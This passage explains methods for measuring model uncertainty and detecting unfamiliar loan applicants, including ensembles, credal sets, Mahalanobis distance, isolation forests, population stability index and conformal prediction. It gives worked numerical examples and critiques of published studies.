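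TabPFN's uncertainty also comes from its artificial datasets. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, explain that pretraining teaches it to reproduce the uncertainty that would be right for datasets of that kind. They compared its 95% intervals for numerical outcomes with those of Gaussian processes, a classical method whose uncertainty depends on a similarity formula chosen by the analyst. Gaussian processes often did better when data were scarce. An exception was an engineering problem with 40 training cases and little noise, where their intervals were so narrow that outcomes falling outside them accounted for almost all of their poor score. TabPFN's intervals were 15 times as wide, and outcomes outside them added very little to its score.

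A loan ends in either default or repayment, so TabPFN gives the lender one probability and no such interval. The lender cannot tell from that number how much of it comes from past loans and how much from the artificial datasets.

### How an ensemble measures model uncertainty

To build an ensemble of neural networks, an analyst trains m networks on the same loans, starting each from different random settings and presenting the loans in a different order. Each network then scores the new applicant. Call the scores p₁ to pₘ. Their mean is the ensemble's default probability:

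mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m

The variance measures how far the networks disagree:

variance = [(p₁ − mean)² + … + (pₘ − mean)²] / (m − 1)

In the earlier example of two applicants at 10%, five networks might give the familiar applicant, with 4,000 similar past loans, 9%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 11%. They might give the unfamiliar applicant, with only three, 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 20%. Both means are 10%, but the variance is 0.00005 for the familiar applicant and 0.00545 for the unfamiliar one. A lender that flags any variance above 0.001 (a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points) would flag only the unfamiliar applicant.

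The same scores also allow an estimate of how much of the total uncertainty is data noise:

mean × (1 − mean) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − mean)²

The left side is the total, which is 0.09 for both applicants. The first term on the right estimates data noise, and the second estimates model uncertainty. The second term is 0.00004 for the familiar applicant and 0.0044 for the unfamiliar one. Even for the unfamiliar applicant, model uncertainty makes up only about 5% of the total, so a lender that looks at the total will hardly notice it.

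A Bayesian neural network replaces the separate networks with a probability distribution over one network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The analyst chooses an initial distribution, and training on the loan data narrows it to weights that fit the data reasonably well. Analysts can't calculate the narrowed distribution exactly for complex networks, so they approximate it. Drawing, say, 100 sets of weights from it gives 100 scores for each applicant, and the analyst calculates their mean and variance as before. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ordinary ensembles are also a form of Bayesian method.

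Boosted-tree models can also form an ensemble. The analyst trains each one on a different random sample of loans or characteristics and again calculates the mean and variance.

A credal set is a set of probabilities that remain plausible given the data, for example every default probability from 5% to 30%. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, uses the width of such sets to measure model uncertainty, with tests on images and text. An analyst can take the lowest and highest scores in an ensemble as the limits of the set. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, instead measure how much evidence lies near the new case. Each past case gets a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how close it is in the network's internal representation. The weights add up to the evidence e, and the weighted default rate is q. The set contains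 every probability p for which

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln(1/α) / e

The left side grows as p moves away from q, and α, a number between 0 and 1, controls how strict the method is. With q at 10% and α at 0.15, evidence equivalent to 4,000 loans gives a set from about 9% to 11%, while evidence equivalent to three loans gives one from almost 0% to 64%. The method's main weakness is how it measures closeness. If the network's internal representation omits the characteristic that makes an applicant unusual, the method will count thousands of past loans as close.

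### Models that agree without evidence

Ensembles, Bayesian networks and credal sets taken from several models all rely on the assumption that models disagree where data are missing. *Bayes2IMC* (2024), a paper on computing hardware for Bayesian networks, describes this disagreement as the ideal response to unfamiliar inputs. The next section covers methods that compare the application itself with past ones and so don't need this assumption.

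Ensemble variance fails to flag the applicant with 12 missed payments. Suppose a lender trains five logistic models on different samples of its loans. All have an intercept of −3, and their slopes are evenly spaced from 0.45 to 0.55. At 12 missed payments they give between 92% and 97%, with a variance of 0.0005. Five boosted-tree models might give 25%, 26%, 27%, 28% and 29%, a variance of 0.00025. Both variances are below the threshold of 0.001, so the lender would treat either ensemble's prediction as well supported. But the two predictions are nearly 70 percentage points apart, so at least one must be badly wrong.

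An ensemble containing both trees and logistic models would reveal the conflict, because the two happen to extrapolate differently for this applicant. It would offer no protection where they extrapolate alike.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, make the general argument that variance measures how far models scatter around their own average, which may itself be far from the truth. They show this with an ensemble of neural networks trained on artificial data. In one region the data have almost no noise, but the underlying curve is hard to learn, and the networks all miss it in the same way. The ensemble's estimate of model uncertainty is therefore low there, and its estimate of data noise is too high. A lender that mistook model error for noise in this way would conclude that more loans to such applicants could not improve its model, even though the model needs the data from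 those loans.

Jiménez and colleagues also point out that different methods capture different parts of the variance. Networks trained on one dataset differ only through random choices in training, so an ensemble of them leaves out the variation that would come from training on a different sample of loans. If the three past borrowers who resemble an applicant all repaid, ten networks may learn a low default probability from the same three loans.

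Sometimes the models in an ensemble disagree even less about unfamiliar cases than about familiar ones. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested them on pictures of house numbers. In theory, the networks should disagree more about the house numbers. But small networks trained on many photographs and large networks trained on few disagreed less about the house numbers than about familiar photographs. In these cases, using the networks' disagreement to pick out unfamiliar images worked worse than guessing. Networks trained on handwritten digits, however, disagreed more about unfamiliar images at every network size. Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain the result with small networks, and whether it occurs with loan data is an open question.

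### Low scores hide disagreement

Variance also shrinks when default probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. For small differences between models:

standard deviation of p ≈ p × (1 − p) × standard deviation of the log-odds

Suppose five networks give one applicant log-odds of default of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The corresponding probabilities run from 27% to 73%, and their variance is 0.034, far above the threshold of 0.001. For a second applicant, each network's log-odds are 5 lower. The spread in log-odds is the same, but the probabilities run from 0.25% to 1.8%, and their variance is 0.00004. Only the first applicant is flagged, although the highest probability for the second is about seven times the lowest.

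The threshold can miss much larger disagreements. If nine networks estimate an applicant's default probability at 0.5% and the tenth estimates 10%, the variance is 0.0009, and she passes with a mean of 1.45%. Small variances do little harm if the true probability lies within the range of the estimates, because a lender with a 10% cutoff would approve her at 0.5% or 5%. They are harmful when all the networks share the same error. If an unfamiliar applicant's true default probability is 20% and every network estimates about 1%, the lender approves her at a low interest rate without any warning that the estimates are wrong.

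Measuring disagreement on the log-odds scale would flag more applicants with low scores, including many for whom the disagreement is irrelevant, such as someone whose estimates range from 0.01% to 0.1%. A lender could instead check whether any network's estimate crosses the cutoff, but that would miss errors that all the networks share.

### An early test on loans

Chen (2022), in *Two-stage Modeling for Prediction with Confidence*, trained an ensemble of ten small networks, each with two hidden units, on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset from the competition site Kaggle. The dataset describes borrowers by ten characteristics, such as age, monthly income and the number of past late payments, and records who fell at least 90 days behind. Chen removed records with missing values and kept a quarter of the rest for testing. The networks' hidden units level off at extreme inputs, so the result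 of Hein and colleagues does not apply, and far from the data each network's prediction settles at a fixed value.

The dataset contains only approved borrowers, so Chen had to simulate refusals. One network, trained on the full training set, stood in for the lender's old model and refused anyone with a default probability above 50%. This removed 2.1% of the training set and put 2.0% of the test set in a refusal region. Chen then trained the ensemble on the remaining borrowers and flagged every test case with a variance above 0.001.

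The ensemble flagged 5.4% of the test set, including 96.2% of the refusal region. Flagging the same number of people at random would have caught only about 5% of the region. Of the 5.4%, roughly 1.9 percentage points were people in the refusal region, and the other 3.5 were people the old model would have approved. Halving the threshold caught the whole region, but Chen does not report how many more people this flagged.

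The second stage tries to reach a decision about flagged applicants by using general knowledge about credit. More missed payments should never make someone safer. If the model is confident about a similar person with fewer missed payments, that person's default probability is therefore a lower bound for the flagged applicant. A computer searches for the most useful comparison:

- It may reduce the characteristics assumed to raise risk, but it must leave all others unchanged.
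- The ensemble's variance for the altered applicant must be below 0.001.
- Among the altered applicants that qualify, it picks the one with the highest mean default probability.

One flagged applicant had been at least 90 days late 15 times, compared with an average of 0.21, and the variance was 0.0015. Reducing the 15 to 5 lowered the variance to the threshold and gave a default probability of 61.2%. Chen concludes that the lender can safely refuse the real applicant, who has ten more late payments. Another applicant had no late payments but had 58 open loans and credit lines and 54 property loans. The search found no usable comparison, because neither number has a simple relationship with risk. Chen leaves such cases to a person.

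In the full dataset, the ensemble flagged 3% of cases. How many of these the second stage can settle depends on the cutoff:

| Cutoff | Flagged cases above the cutoff | Flagged cases left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.0% | 89.0% |
| 40% | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| 30% | 66.6% | 33.4% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 9.6% |

A lower bound on an applicant's default probability can justify refusal but not approval. If the probability is at least 12%, a lender with a 10% cutoff can refuse. If it is at least 3%, the true figure could be 4% or 40%, and the lender still doesn't know whether to approve. Chen presents it as a success that only 0.3% of all cases remain undecided at a 10% cutoff, but out of 10,000 applicants, the method would flag about 300, of whom it would refuse 271, send 29 to a person and approve none.

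Approval requires an upper bound. Chen did not calculate any because unfamiliar applicants usually have unusually high values, and an upper bound would have to come from people with even higher values. The data contain even less about those people. The method therefore cannot support approving an unfamiliar applicant who would repay.

The search also tends to select unreliable comparisons. It maximises default probability within the variance limit, so it tends to select altered applicants at the edge of that limit, as with the 61.2%. It is also more likely to select applicants whose default probability the ensemble overestimates by chance. An error of a few percentage points makes no difference at 61%, but it can change the decision when the bound is 11% and the cutoff is 10%.

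The test of the first stage was easier than real lending in several ways. A network similar to those in the ensemble created the refusal region, using the same characteristics. Real refusals can depend on information the model never receives, such as the court judgments in Kozodoi and colleagues' example. The simulated lender refused only 2% of people, whereas Monedo turned down 60% to 80%. The old model gave everyone in the region a default probability above 50%. If the ensemble also gave these people middling or high scores, they were in the range where variance is largest. The test therefore provides little evidence about unfamiliar applicants with scores near 0%.

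Detecting unfamiliar applicants is also a different task from finding wrong probabilities. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared 14 methods using images that many people had labelled, so the true probability of each label was roughly known. Some methods that ranked near the top on one task, such as spotting unfamiliar images, ranked near the bottom on another, such as identifying the predictions with the largest avoidable error. Each loan has only one outcome, so nobody can repeat this test for individual applicants. The people in Chen's refusal region had received credit, so Chen could have compared their predicted and observed default rates, but reports no such comparison.

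The second stage also appears to contain an error. Chen lists monthly income, together with late payments and the number of dependants, among the characteristics assumed to raise the default probability, although higher income normally lowers risk. If the method also makes this assumption, the search could take a flagged applicant who earns $8,000 a month, reduce her income to $2,000, find a default probability of 12% and treat that as a lower bound. A lender with a 10% cutoff would then refuse her, even though her true default probability might be 6%. The table of undecided cases is also captioned "Taiwan dataset", although the text describes only the Kaggle data. These problems cast doubt on the 0.3% figure but not on the 96.2%.

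### "Calibrated Credit Intelligence"

Nayak (2026), in *Calibrated Credit Intelligence*, applies a Bayesian network to newer data from the lender Home Credit. The system averages the network's default probability with that of a boosted-tree model trained to limit differences between groups, and then applies temperature scaling. Nayak trained it on earlier weeks, calibrated it on later ones and tested it on later ones still, which is closer to real use than a random split. The paper reports better results than seven other models, including three well-known boosted-tree programs:

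| Model | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.865 | 0.102 | 0.032 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.899 | 0.091 | 0.021 |
| Bayesian network alone | 0.888 | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Nayak's combined system | 0.912 | 0.087 | 0.015 |

These figures are hard to interpret because Nayak does not give the number of loans, the week that separates training from testing or, most importantly, the default rate. If 9.6% of borrowers defaulted, giving everyone a default probability of 9.6% would produce a Brier score of 0.096 × 0.904, or 0.087, the same as the combined system's. If fewer defaulted, giving everyone the actual default rate as their probability would have beaten the system.

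The paper's other results suggest a default rate below 9.6%. Nayak reports that the system catches 50.9% of defaulters while wrongly flagging 1% of repayers. The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the share of flagged people who really default, averaged over every level of defaulters caught. If the default rate were 9.6% or more, the AUC of 0.912 and the 50.9% catch rate would together require this area to be at least 0.49, but Nayak reports 0.438. A default rate below 9.6% would mean that the Brier score is worse than a constant forecast's. That is very hard to reconcile with such a good ranking and an ECE of only 0.015, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong.

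The comparison also omits the most informative baselines: an ensemble of boosted-tree models and a version of the system without temperature scaling. Some of the improvement may come from averaging two models, or from calibrating one system more carefully than the others. The Bayesian network alone has nearly the same ECE as CatBoost (0.020 against 0.021), so there is little sign that the Bayesian part improves calibration.

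A more basic limit for unfamiliar applicants is that the system averages the trees' and the Bayesian network's predictions using the same weights for everyone, even though it calculates the variance of the network's predictions for each applicant. With equal weights, if the trees give the applicant with 12 missed payments a 27% probability of default and the network gives 95%, the combined probability is 61%, however large the variance is. The variance only appears next to this number, as a possible reason to send the case to a person.

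Nayak never tests whether predictions with a high variance were less accurate, or whether that variance rises for unfamiliar applicants. As a simple test, an analyst could sort the loans from later weeks into bands by variance and compare the average predicted default probability with the observed default rate in each band.

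## Detecting unfamiliar applicants from the application data

A lender can compare an application with past ones before looking at any prediction, instead of relying on disagreement within an ensemble. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that most methods reduce this comparison to a single score and flag every applicant who scores above a threshold. The methods differ in what they treat as unusual, but all have trouble with loan applications, which mix amounts, such as income, with categories, such as occupation.

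### Field checks and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest detector checks each field separately. The lender stores the range of each numeric field and the list of categories found among past borrowers, and the score is the number of fields in a new application that fall outside those ranges or lists. This detector flags the applicant with 12 missed payments, whom both ensembles in the previous section did not flag, and any applicant with an occupation that no past borrower had.

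A missing-value check counts the blank fields in an application. It has to run before anyone fills the blanks with averages, a common step in preparing data. Once filled this way, an almost empty application gets an ordinary score from a detector that measures distance from the average.

If the accepted range for each field covers every past borrower, a single borrower with an income of $50,000 a month extends the income range to that amount. Narrower limits avoid this but cause false alarms. If they exclude the most extreme 1% of borrowers on each of 18 unrelated fields, they flag about 17% of ordinary applicants (1 − 0.99¹⁸).

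Range checks also miss rare combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance D takes these into account:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the applicant's values and μ the list of past borrowers' averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each field varies and how closely each pair of fields moves together. With only two fields, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

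where z₁ and z₂ are the distances from the two averages in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the fields.

Suppose past borrowers earn $4,000 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and owe $20,000, with a standard deviation of $6,000. People who earn more also tend to owe more, so the correlation is 0.8. One applicant earns $5,500 and owes $29,000. Another owes the same but earns only $2,500. All these values are 1.5 standard deviations from the average, and about 13% of borrowers are at least that far out on either field. For the first applicant:

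D² = (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5

For the second, z₁ is −1.5, so the middle term changes sign:

D² = (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5

If both fields follow a normal distribution, 29% of borrowers have a D² above 2.5, but only about one in 77,000 has a D² above 22.5. A lender that also records the debt-to-income ratio could catch the second applicant with a range check on that ratio. But 18 fields form 153 pairs, and a lender is unlikely to define a ratio for each.

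Categories cause trouble because the formula needs numbers. Analysts usually turn a category into a yes-or-no column for each possible value, coded as 1 or 0. Suppose one in 1,000 past borrowers chose the 31st as their statement date. That column has a standard deviation of 0.032, so an applicant who chooses the 31st is 32 standard deviations from the average. If the column is unrelated to the others, this choice adds 999 to D², over 40 times as much as the worrying combination of income and debt. If no past borrower had a value, its column has no variance and D² can't be calculated at all.

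Irrelevant information makes distance less useful for detecting unfamiliar cases, even when every input is a number. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) computed Mahalanobis distances from the internal features of four image models. Keeping only the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the AUC by more than ten percentage points on average. Choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one kind of unfamiliar image made other kinds harder to detect.

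### Neighbours and random cuts

The Mahalanobis distance treats past borrowers as one cloud around an average. If a lender serves students and pensioners, the average age may be 45, and a 45-year-old applicant will look ordinary even though the lender has never had a customer that age. Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this by measuring how far the applicant is from a similar past borrower, such as the tenth most similar. A large distance means few similar loans exist. Löhr and colleagues' count of nearby evidence, described in the previous section, uses the same idea but measures closeness inside a neural network.

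When applications contain both amounts and categories, measuring the distance between applicants requires deciding how large a difference in income is equivalent to a different occupation. If amounts are in standard deviations and categories are in 0-or-1 columns, any change of category counts as √2, or 1.41, standard deviations. An applicant who differs from a past borrower only in occupation, region and loan purpose is then √6, or 2.45, standard deviations away. If the standard deviation of income is $1,000 a month, an applicant who differs only in income is equally far away when the difference is $2,450 a month. Nothing in the data justifies this equivalence, and each additional irrelevant field makes similar borrowers look further apart.

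An isolation forest needs no distance. It takes a random sample of, for instance, 256 past borrowers, picks a random field and a random cutting point, splits the sample there, and continues until everyone is alone. It then repeats this with many samples. Unusual people end up alone after few cuts. If h is the average number of cuts an applicant needs and c is the number expected for a sample of that size, the score is

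s = 2^(−h/c)

For 256 borrowers c is about 10.2, so someone who needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5 and someone who needs five scores 0.71.

Each cut uses only one field, so the forest finds rare combinations only by chance. To single out the applicant with low income and high debt, it has to cut on both fields early, and with 18 fields the chance that the first two cuts use this pair is 0.6%. Categories also distort the choice of cuts. If occupation takes up 100 columns and the other fields take up 17, up to 85% of the cuts are on occupation. The forest also can't cut on an occupation that is absent from the past loans, so a completely new one has little effect on the applicant's outlier score. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which presents a pretrained outlier detector, still treats the isolation forest as a strong baseline for data with categories.

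### Density models and a trained comparison

Density models estimate how common an application is among past borrowers, and an application with a low density counts as unusual. One such model, probabilistic principal component analysis, describes borrowers by the few directions in which they vary most. A related method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each application to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The network learns to reconstruct typical borrowers' applications well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual borrower.

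The density of an amount depends on the scale used. If incomes of $2,000 and $20,000 have the same density per dollar, switching to the logarithm of income makes the second ten times as dense as the first. Probabilities for categories don't depend on a scale, so the relative weight of amounts and categories changes with how the analyst codes the amounts.

Even a perfect density model can be poor at detecting unfamiliar cases. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar cases follow a normal distribution centered on 0 and unfamiliar cases follow the same distribution shifted to center on 2. A density model gives 2 and −2 the same score because they are equally rare among familiar cases. But 2 is about seven times as common among unfamiliar cases as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times as common among familiar cases as among unfamiliar ones.

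That comparison is the likelihood ratio, how common a case is among unfamiliar applicants divided by how common it is among familiar ones. Paplhám and colleagues point out that no other score catches more unfamiliar cases at a given rate of false alarms. A lender can approximate it by training a classifier to tell past borrowers from current applicants. The inputs are the application fields of both groups, and the output is the probability c that an application is a current one. With equal numbers from each group, and if 2% of the current applicants are unfamiliar and the rest resemble past borrowers,

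c / (1 − c) = 0.98 + 0.02 × likelihood ratio

An applicant with a likelihood ratio of 100 gets a c of 75%, while one who could only be familiar gets 49.5%. Because c rises with the likelihood ratio, ranking applicants by either gives the same order. The left-hand side can also be used to weight past loans.

If the classifier consists of decision trees, it can handle different types of fields without a rule for weighing a difference in one field against a difference in another. However, it learns every difference between the training data and current applicants, including harmless ones. If the lender changed its code for "retired" last month, the classifier will perfectly distinguish current retired applicants from those in the training data. It also needs a batch of current applicants to learn from, so it can't recognise the first member of a new group.

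In experiments with images, training models on examples of unfamiliar inputs helped them detect some new ones but not others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) found that a classifier trained with arbitrary other images was more reliable than an outlier detector that had seen only familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The model then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

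### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, the lender runs the detector on past borrowers whose data wasn't used to build it. If the lender chooses a threshold that 5% of these borrowers exceed, about 5% of familiar applicants will be flagged by mistake, provided that they still resemble those borrowers. The lender can do this without any unfamiliar applicants, but needs some to measure how many the detector catches. Lenders can only imitate such applicants, for instance by leaving all freelancers out of the training data and testing whether the detector flags them.

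Suppose 2% of 10,000 applicants are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Applicants | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Familiar | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged applicants are unfamiliar. If the lender raises the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 1%, and the detector then catches 60% of unfamiliar applicants, it flags 120 of them and 98 familiar applicants. Reviewers have 452 fewer cases, but the detector misses 80 unfamiliar applicants instead of 20.

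Such a detector can look better in published results than it would be in use. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) names two standard measures, the AUC and the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar cases. The AUC here is the chance that a random unfamiliar case scores higher than a random familiar one. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the detector in the table has an AUC of 0.98, although 73% of its flags are wrong. Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar applicants are. Manchingal notes that the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on their rarity, is more informative when unfamiliar applicants are rare.

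### Tests on tables

Little of the evidence on tabular data concerns loans, and the best-known lending test measures how much accuracy models lose on unfamiliar applicants, not whether those applicants can be detected. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 prediction tasks in which the test population differs from the training population. In one, models predict whether a borrower with a home-equity credit line fell at least 90 days behind within two years. The models were trained on people whose third-party risk estimate was above 63 and tested on people below it. The accuracy of a tuned boosted-tree model fell by 22.6 percentage points, the second-largest drop in the benchmark, compared with a median drop of 5.1 points. None of the other methods, including several designed to cope with such changes, consistently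 beat boosted trees.

The drop shows how badly a credit model can do with a different population, but it doesn't measure how well a detector would identify that population. Detection would be trivial here because a range check on the risk estimate would flag the entire test population. The dataset is also small. *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a version with 9,690 people. Loza and colleagues' test of pretrained models drew on the same credit lines.

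*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from 588 characteristics, mainly to test whether the models' own uncertainty revealed unfamiliar patients. It also tested two detectors that used only the patient data, a probabilistic principal component model and an autoencoder. When one randomly chosen characteristic was multiplied by 10 to 10,000, most uncertainty measures did worse than guessing, while the two data-based detectors improved as the values became more extreme. These detectors were also the best at recognising patients from a different hospital database.

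When Ulmer and colleagues left a whole patient group out of training, such as elective admissions or people with epilepsy, the detection methods clearly picked out only newborns. The other groups differed significantly from the remaining patients in many characteristics, but their members were scattered among those patients. The same could happen with freelancers, whose average income and debts may differ from those of employees even if nearly every freelancer resembles some employee.

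More recent benchmarks are larger, but most test outlier detection, which means finding rare rows within a dataset. *MacrOData* (2026) collects thousands of datasets for this task, and *LLM as Detector* (2026) compares 16 methods on 24 datasets, half of which mix numerical and categorical fields. Even a lending dataset in such a benchmark would test whether a detector finds unusual borrowers, not whether it finds applicants from a population the lender never served. *From Zero to Hero* adds that most public benchmarks consist mainly of numerical fields, and that their categorical fields often have little to do with what makes a row anomalous. It used online payment fraud data for a test with categorical fields.

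*Continual Contrastive Learning on Tabular Data with Out of Distribution* (2025) studies unfamiliar cases but names no lending dataset. It also uses existing detectors to label rows as unfamiliar, so it tests only cases that a detector can find. *CCD* (2026) develops detection for pretrained tabular models like TabPFN. The closest test on lending data is still Chen's, which used ensemble disagreement and simulated refusals. Little is known about how well the detectors in this section would perform on real loan applicants.

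### Unusual but well predicted

Li and colleagues argue that common detection methods measure the wrong thing. They mainly criticize detectors built on a predictive model's internal features or uncertainty. These detectors measure whether the features are atypical or the prediction is uncertain, but the user wants to know whether the case comes from a different population. For example, a model trained to tell cats from trucks and airplanes doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they used such a model's features to detect dogs, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance.

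Detectors that work from the application data avoid this problem because they never use what the default model learned. But lenders mainly want to know whether the default probability is wrong, and Paplhám and colleagues show that even the best possible detection score, the likelihood ratio, contains no information about prediction error. In the hospital study, the two hospital databases were almost completely separate, so patients from one were easy to recognise as unfamiliar to a model trained on the other, yet the models predicted deaths among them well. Emergency admissions went almost undetected when left out of training, but the models' AUC for them was only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.84 for patients in general.

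Detectors of this kind cannot find applicants whose applications look ordinary but whose predicted default probabilities are wrong, such as those with a court judgment in Kozodoi and colleagues' example.

Combining a detector with other signals, as its defenders usually suggest, can prevent a needless referral but can also miss a necessary one. For example, an applicant with ordinary finances has chosen the 31st as her statement date. Her squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1,000, so the detector flags her. But the ensemble's predictions agree on a default probability of 6%, which is well supported because the date has no bearing on repayment. A lender that refers only applicants flagged by both the detector and the ensemble correctly lets her through. The same rule also wrongly lets through the applicant with 12 missed payments, because the ensembles' predictions for him agreed too.

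Referring every applicant flagged by either signal would catch him, but it would also refer her. If each signal has a 5% false-alarm rate and the two are independent, false alarms among 9,800 familiar applicants would rise from 490 to about 956. Li and colleagues' experiments also give little reason to expect much from combining signals. Adding a Mahalanobis score to a confidence score helped some models with some images but brought no consistent gain.

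A third signal would be whether the default probability changes when a common value replaces the unusual one. Her default probability stays at 6% with a different statement date, so the date seems not to matter. But the boosted trees' 27% also stays the same when missed payments are reduced from 12 to four. An unchanged probability can therefore mean that a field is irrelevant or that the model hasn't learned its effect.

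Telling these two cases apart takes knowledge of credit that isn't in the data. A credit officer knows that missed payments matter and statement dates don't, and can remove the dates from the detector's inputs. "One signal among several" is therefore a good answer to the objection only if someone has judged whether each field matters.

### Monitoring the whole intake

Lenders also compare all current applicants with past borrowers as a group. The usual tool is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides people into bands, by income or score for instance, and compares the share of past borrowers in each band (e) with the share of current applicants (a):

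PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

If freelancers rise from 2% to 20% and everyone else falls from 98% to 80%:

PSI = 0.18 × ln(0.20 / 0.02) − 0.18 × ln(0.80 / 0.98) = 0.414 + 0.037 = 0.451

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and a PSI above 0.25 means a major change. Small intakes need more caution because, with ten bands and 100 applicants, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09.

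PSI measures change across the whole applicant pool, so it can't show whether a particular applicant is unfamiliar. If a lender's customers change from 70% private-sector and 30% public-sector employees to the reverse, the PSI is 0.68, although past loans include plenty of both. The PSI is only 0.057 if freelancers rise from 0.1% to 2% of applicants, yet 200 of 10,000 applicants now belong to a group the lender hardly knows.

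If no past borrowers were freelancers, the formula would divide by zero. Analysts then replace the zero with a small number, and the PSI depends on which number they choose. With 0.1% it is again 0.057, but with 0.01% it is 0.106, which is above the first threshold.

A PSI for each field also misses changes in how fields relate to each other. Incomes and debts could each keep the same distribution while the link between them disappears, and both indices would be zero. The classifier that separates past borrowers from current applicants can detect this. An AUC near 0.5 on cases it wasn't trained on means it found no difference between the groups.

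Even a reliable measure of how much the applicants have changed may poorly predict the loss of accuracy. Gardner and colleagues estimated the change in inputs for all 15 tasks and found no clear relation to the loss of accuracy. By their rough measure, the inputs changed about four times as much in an unemployment-prediction task as in the home-equity task, but accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points, compared with 22.6 in the home-equity task. Loss of accuracy did correlate, at about 0.7, with a change in how common the outcome was. In the home-equity data, the outcome rate differed by 31 percentage points between the two populations. A lender can calculate the PSI on the day the applications arrive, but it learns the new default rate only as the loans fall due.

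## Prediction sets that widen when applicants differ from past borrowers

A detector can flag an unfamiliar applicant, but it doesn't change the predicted default probability. Conformal prediction instead gives each applicant a prediction set, which lists the outcomes it can't rule out: repay, default, or both. The lender chooses the coverage, which is how often the set should contain the true outcome, such as 90% of the time. The method reaches this target with any model, as long as new applicants come from the same population as the loans used to set it up. Unfamiliar applicants don't meet that condition, and giving past loans different weights can only partly correct for this.

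### From 999 loans to a prediction set

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, needs some loans with known outcomes that the model did not learn from. With 999 of these calibration loans and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. The model predicts a default probability for each of the 999 loans.
2. The lender gives each loan a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the actual outcome fits the prediction. A simple choice, which *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) gives as an example, is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to what happened. A borrower with a default probability of 20% scores 0.2 if she repaid and 0.8 if she defaulted.
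3. The lender sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as the threshold. The rank is 0.9 × (999 + 1).
4. For a new applicant, the lender works out the score each outcome would have, and includes every outcome whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.6, an applicant with a 20% probability of default gets a set containing only "repay", because repaying scores 0.2 and defaulting scores 0.8. At 45%, the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, so the set contains both outcomes. At 75%, it contains only "default".

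The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new loan was equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence of 1,000 loans. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 lowest. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) sets out this argument and adds that, without tied scores, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), here 0.1 percentage points. A poor model also reaches the target, but more of its sets contain both outcomes.

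A set containing only "repay" supports approval, and one containing only "default" supports refusal. A set with both outcomes supports neither decision, so the lender has to refer the application or decide some other way. A set can also be empty. If the threshold is 0.3 and an applicant's predicted chance of repaying is 50%, both outcomes score 0.5, which is too high for either to be included. An empty set is always wrong, because the applicant will either repay or default. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) treats both empty sets and sets above a chosen size as abstentions.

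The 90% coverage rate describes the procedure over many applicants, not any one applicant's chance of repaying. With a threshold of 0.6, an applicant with a 35% probability of default gets a prediction set containing only "repay", even though a lender that accepts at most a 10% probability of default should refuse her.

### Missing every defaulter

Prediction sets can meet their average coverage target and still miss every case of a rare outcome. Suppose 50 of the 999 calibration loans defaulted and the model gave nobody a default probability above 40%. The 949 repaid loans all score 0.4 or less and the 50 defaulted loans all score 0.6 or more, so the 900th lowest score belongs to a repaid loan. If that score is 0.12, a set includes "default" only when the default probability is at least 88%. No set therefore includes "default", and the sets miss every defaulter even though coverage is 90%.

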